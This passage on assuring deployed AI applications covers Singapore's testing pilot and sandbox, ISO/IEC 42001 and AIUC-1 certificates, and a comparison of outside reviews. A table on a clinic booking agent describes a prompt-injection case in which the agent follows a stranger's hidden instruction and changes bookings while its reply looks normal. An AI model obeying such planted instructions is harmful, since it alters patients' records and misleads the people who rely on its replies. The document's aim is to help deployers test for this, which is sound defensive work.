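METR reviewed an argument about models, while testers in Singapore examined the applications that companies build with them. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025.

The organisers matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. TechNode Global reports that the participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and from ten industries, including finance and healthcare. The ground rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* required each application to be live or on its way to going live. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application. Each pair had to test the whole application, using technical tests rather than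 checks on whether people had followed procedures.

Like Ghosh and colleagues at NVIDIA, the pairs tested whole applications because a model can pass its own tests and still fail as part of a larger system. The AI Verify Foundation adds that the acceptable error rate depends on the use. A made-up fact may be tolerable in a company's internal help desk but not in a clinical application.

A health or finance deployer therefore had to work out which mistakes mattered before anyone could test for them. When software summarises hospital letters, leaving out an allergy is far worse than writing a clumsy sentence. If software that helps a bank investigate suspicious payments puts the wrong customer's name in a summary, the bank could investigate an innocent person. A testing firm can measure either mistake, but it may need a doctor or an investigator to recognise one.

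### What the organisers learned

In a statement quoted by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, the organisers said human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. They also found that suitable test data rarely existed, so the pairs had to create it. They advised testers to check the steps inside an application as well as its final output, much as NVIDIA's probes do, and to be careful when using AI models as judges.

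A made-up test of the hospital summariser shows why the experts are hard to replace. An AI judge reads 500 summaries, passes 480 and flags 20. A doctor checks all 20, then also checks 60 chosen at random from those that passed, and finds three serious omissions:

3 ÷ 60 = 5%

5% of 480 = 24

The best estimate is that the judge missed 24 bad summaries, more than the total it flagged. With only 60 checked, the true figure could be from about 8 to 66. Checking only the flagged summaries is the natural way to save the doctor's time, but the hospital would then have learned almost nothing about the bad summaries the judge missed.

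The pilot did not show how often such applications fail. The organisations had volunteered for outside testing, so they were probably more careful than average, and 17 applications are too few to represent ten industries. The organisers mainly wanted to develop norms for testing and help a market for it grow. Taking part did not mean an application was approved, and a hospital that took part still had to decide whether its results were good enough.

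### Data leakage, prompt injection and agents

After the pilot, IMDA consulted on a starter kit of voluntary guidelines for testing applications. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks the kit covered at that stage: hallucination (false output presented as fact), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. Data leakage comes under data disclosure, and prompt injection under adversarial attack.

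Neither unsafe generalisation nor harmful tool calls have their own heading, though unsafe generalisation could appear in tests of any of the four if the testers change the conditions. A tester can still use the list for an agent, but needs to check what the agent does as well as what it writes. The table applies the list to the clinic's appointment agent.

| Risk in the starter kit | What to look for in the agent's replies | What to look for in its tool calls |
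|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | An appointment time that does not exist | A booking moved because of a request that no patient made |
| Undesirable content | Medical advice | Advice written into the notes field of a booking |
| Data disclosure | Another patient's details | Searches of records the task did not require |
| Adversarial attack | A reply that follows a stranger's hidden instruction | A diary changed by that instruction, even if the reply looks normal |

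The last row is the easiest to overlook. A test that checks only the agent's email would record a success if the agent politely refused a malicious request there, even if it had already moved the booking.

The Global AI Assurance Sandbox replaced the pilot on 7 July 2025 and is still running. It connects people who build or deploy AI applications with specialist testers, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. Unlike Utah's programme, it does not relax any rules, so a bank or hospital that uses it must still satisfy its own regulator.

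Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* reports that eleven principles guide the evaluations, and that the organisers have mapped them to several international frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001. Companies increasingly mention this standard when they sell AI to banks and hospitals. The mapping helps people compare requirements, but applications tested in the sandbox do not receive an ISO certificate.

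### What a certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for managing AI. To certify a company against it, an auditor checks that the company has a working management system within a stated scope. The system includes policies, people responsible for them, a process for assessing risks, and a way of correcting problems. The auditor does not certify that any particular agent is safe.

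The certificate, like a compliance checklist, covers process, so a company can meet the standard and still accept too much risk. Haddon-Cave complained that audits of military safety cases tended to look at process rather than substance.

The AIUC-1 standard deals more directly with the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability, and effects on society. Certification requires an audit of the controls and technical tests of the agent, and the tests must be repeated while the certificate is valid.

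An insurer has a reason to care about the result, since it may have to pay if an agent does harm. It also has a reason to certify many agents, because each one is a possible customer. Which incentive is stronger depends on the size of the claims, and the market is too new for anyone to know how large they will be.

| Question from a hospital or bank | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the auditor assess? | How an organisation manages AI | The controls and test results for an agent |
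| Has anyone attacked the agent? | The certificate does not show this | Yes, with the attacks in the test programme |
| Does it cover our tools, data and instructions? | No | Only if they were part of the tested system |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable for our patients or customers? | No answer | No answer |

A deployer can still use either certificate as evidence for a narrow claim. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can support the claim that a supplier has a process for handling reports of faults. An AIUC-1 certificate can support the claim that someone outside the supplier tested the agent for data leakage on a certain date. The deployer should ask for the scope, the model version and the test results behind the certificate, and then test anything it has added to the agent. If a bank connects a certified agent to its payment system, for example, that connection may never have been tested.

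### Judging a review

The table compares the three reviews on six points that a bank or hospital can ask about before relying on such a review. The METR column covers the October review, which METR carried out under the older terms.

| | QinetiQ and the Nimrod | METR and the risk report | Singapore's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separate company, advising a team that wrote part of the safety case | Nonprofit with social ties to AI companies' staff | A firm that had neither built nor deployed the application |
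| Payment | From the ministry | No cash from AI companies, but free use of their models | Testing firms sell this service to companies like those they tested |
| Access | Could read BAE's reports but did not | Anthropic's full internal report and nothing more | The application itself |
| Competence | Aviation specialists, but poorly briefed for the decisive meeting | Specialists in advanced AI models | Specialists in testing, who needed experts from each field |
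| Publication | None that warned the crews | In full, although Anthropic could have vetoed it | Main report and 17 case studies, from the organisers |
| Power to stop deployment | Could withhold its approval | None | None |

QinetiQ was a separate company from the manufacturer whose work it was checking, and the ministry paid it. This formal independence did not save the Nimrod, because QinetiQ was unwilling to read the documents and disappoint people who wanted to finish. A bank can make that kind of failure less likely by requiring reviewers to list which hazards, trajectories and test results they examined, and what they found wrong. An approval with no findings should make the bank suspicious, because almost every real safety case has flaws.

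If a software supplier chooses and pays the reviewer of its own agent, a reviewer who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The hospital could instead choose the reviewer and have the supplier pay a fixed fee in advance, whatever the result. Small hospitals that buy the same agent could share one review and then each test their own installation.

Reviewers need access and expertise that match the question they are asked. METR could find gaps in Anthropic's reasoning by reading it, but would have needed much more access to find a missing incident. Mindgard's experts in AI attacks could show that Doctronic's public chatbot was vulnerable, but that expertise did not qualify them to decide whether a patient needed a blood test before a prescription renewal. For a medical agent, a hospital will usually need at least two kinds of reviewer, such as security testers and doctors. It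 should make sure that they talk to each other, because a doctor may not realise that a stranger can change a dose unit, and a tester who finds this out may not realise that the change is dangerous.

Publishing a review's findings most helps people who had no part in choosing the reviewer. Hospitals and banks cannot publish patient records or details of an unfixed security flaw, but they can publish the claim under review, the number of cases tested, the failures by type, and a description of what they left out. Utah's outside validation of Doctronic's data could set a good example if the state publishes the findings this way.

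None of the reviewers in the table could ground an aircraft or switch off a model. Outside reviewers rarely have that power, and giving it to a private testing firm could cause problems because the firm would not be accountable to patients who lost a useful service. But someone with that power has to act on what reviewers find. Before the review starts, a hospital's board could decide that an agent may not go live, or must go back to drafting replies for staff, until any problem the reviewers find that could seriously injure a patient is resolved. If the board later overrules the reviewer, it should have to record its reasons and name the person responsible for the decision.
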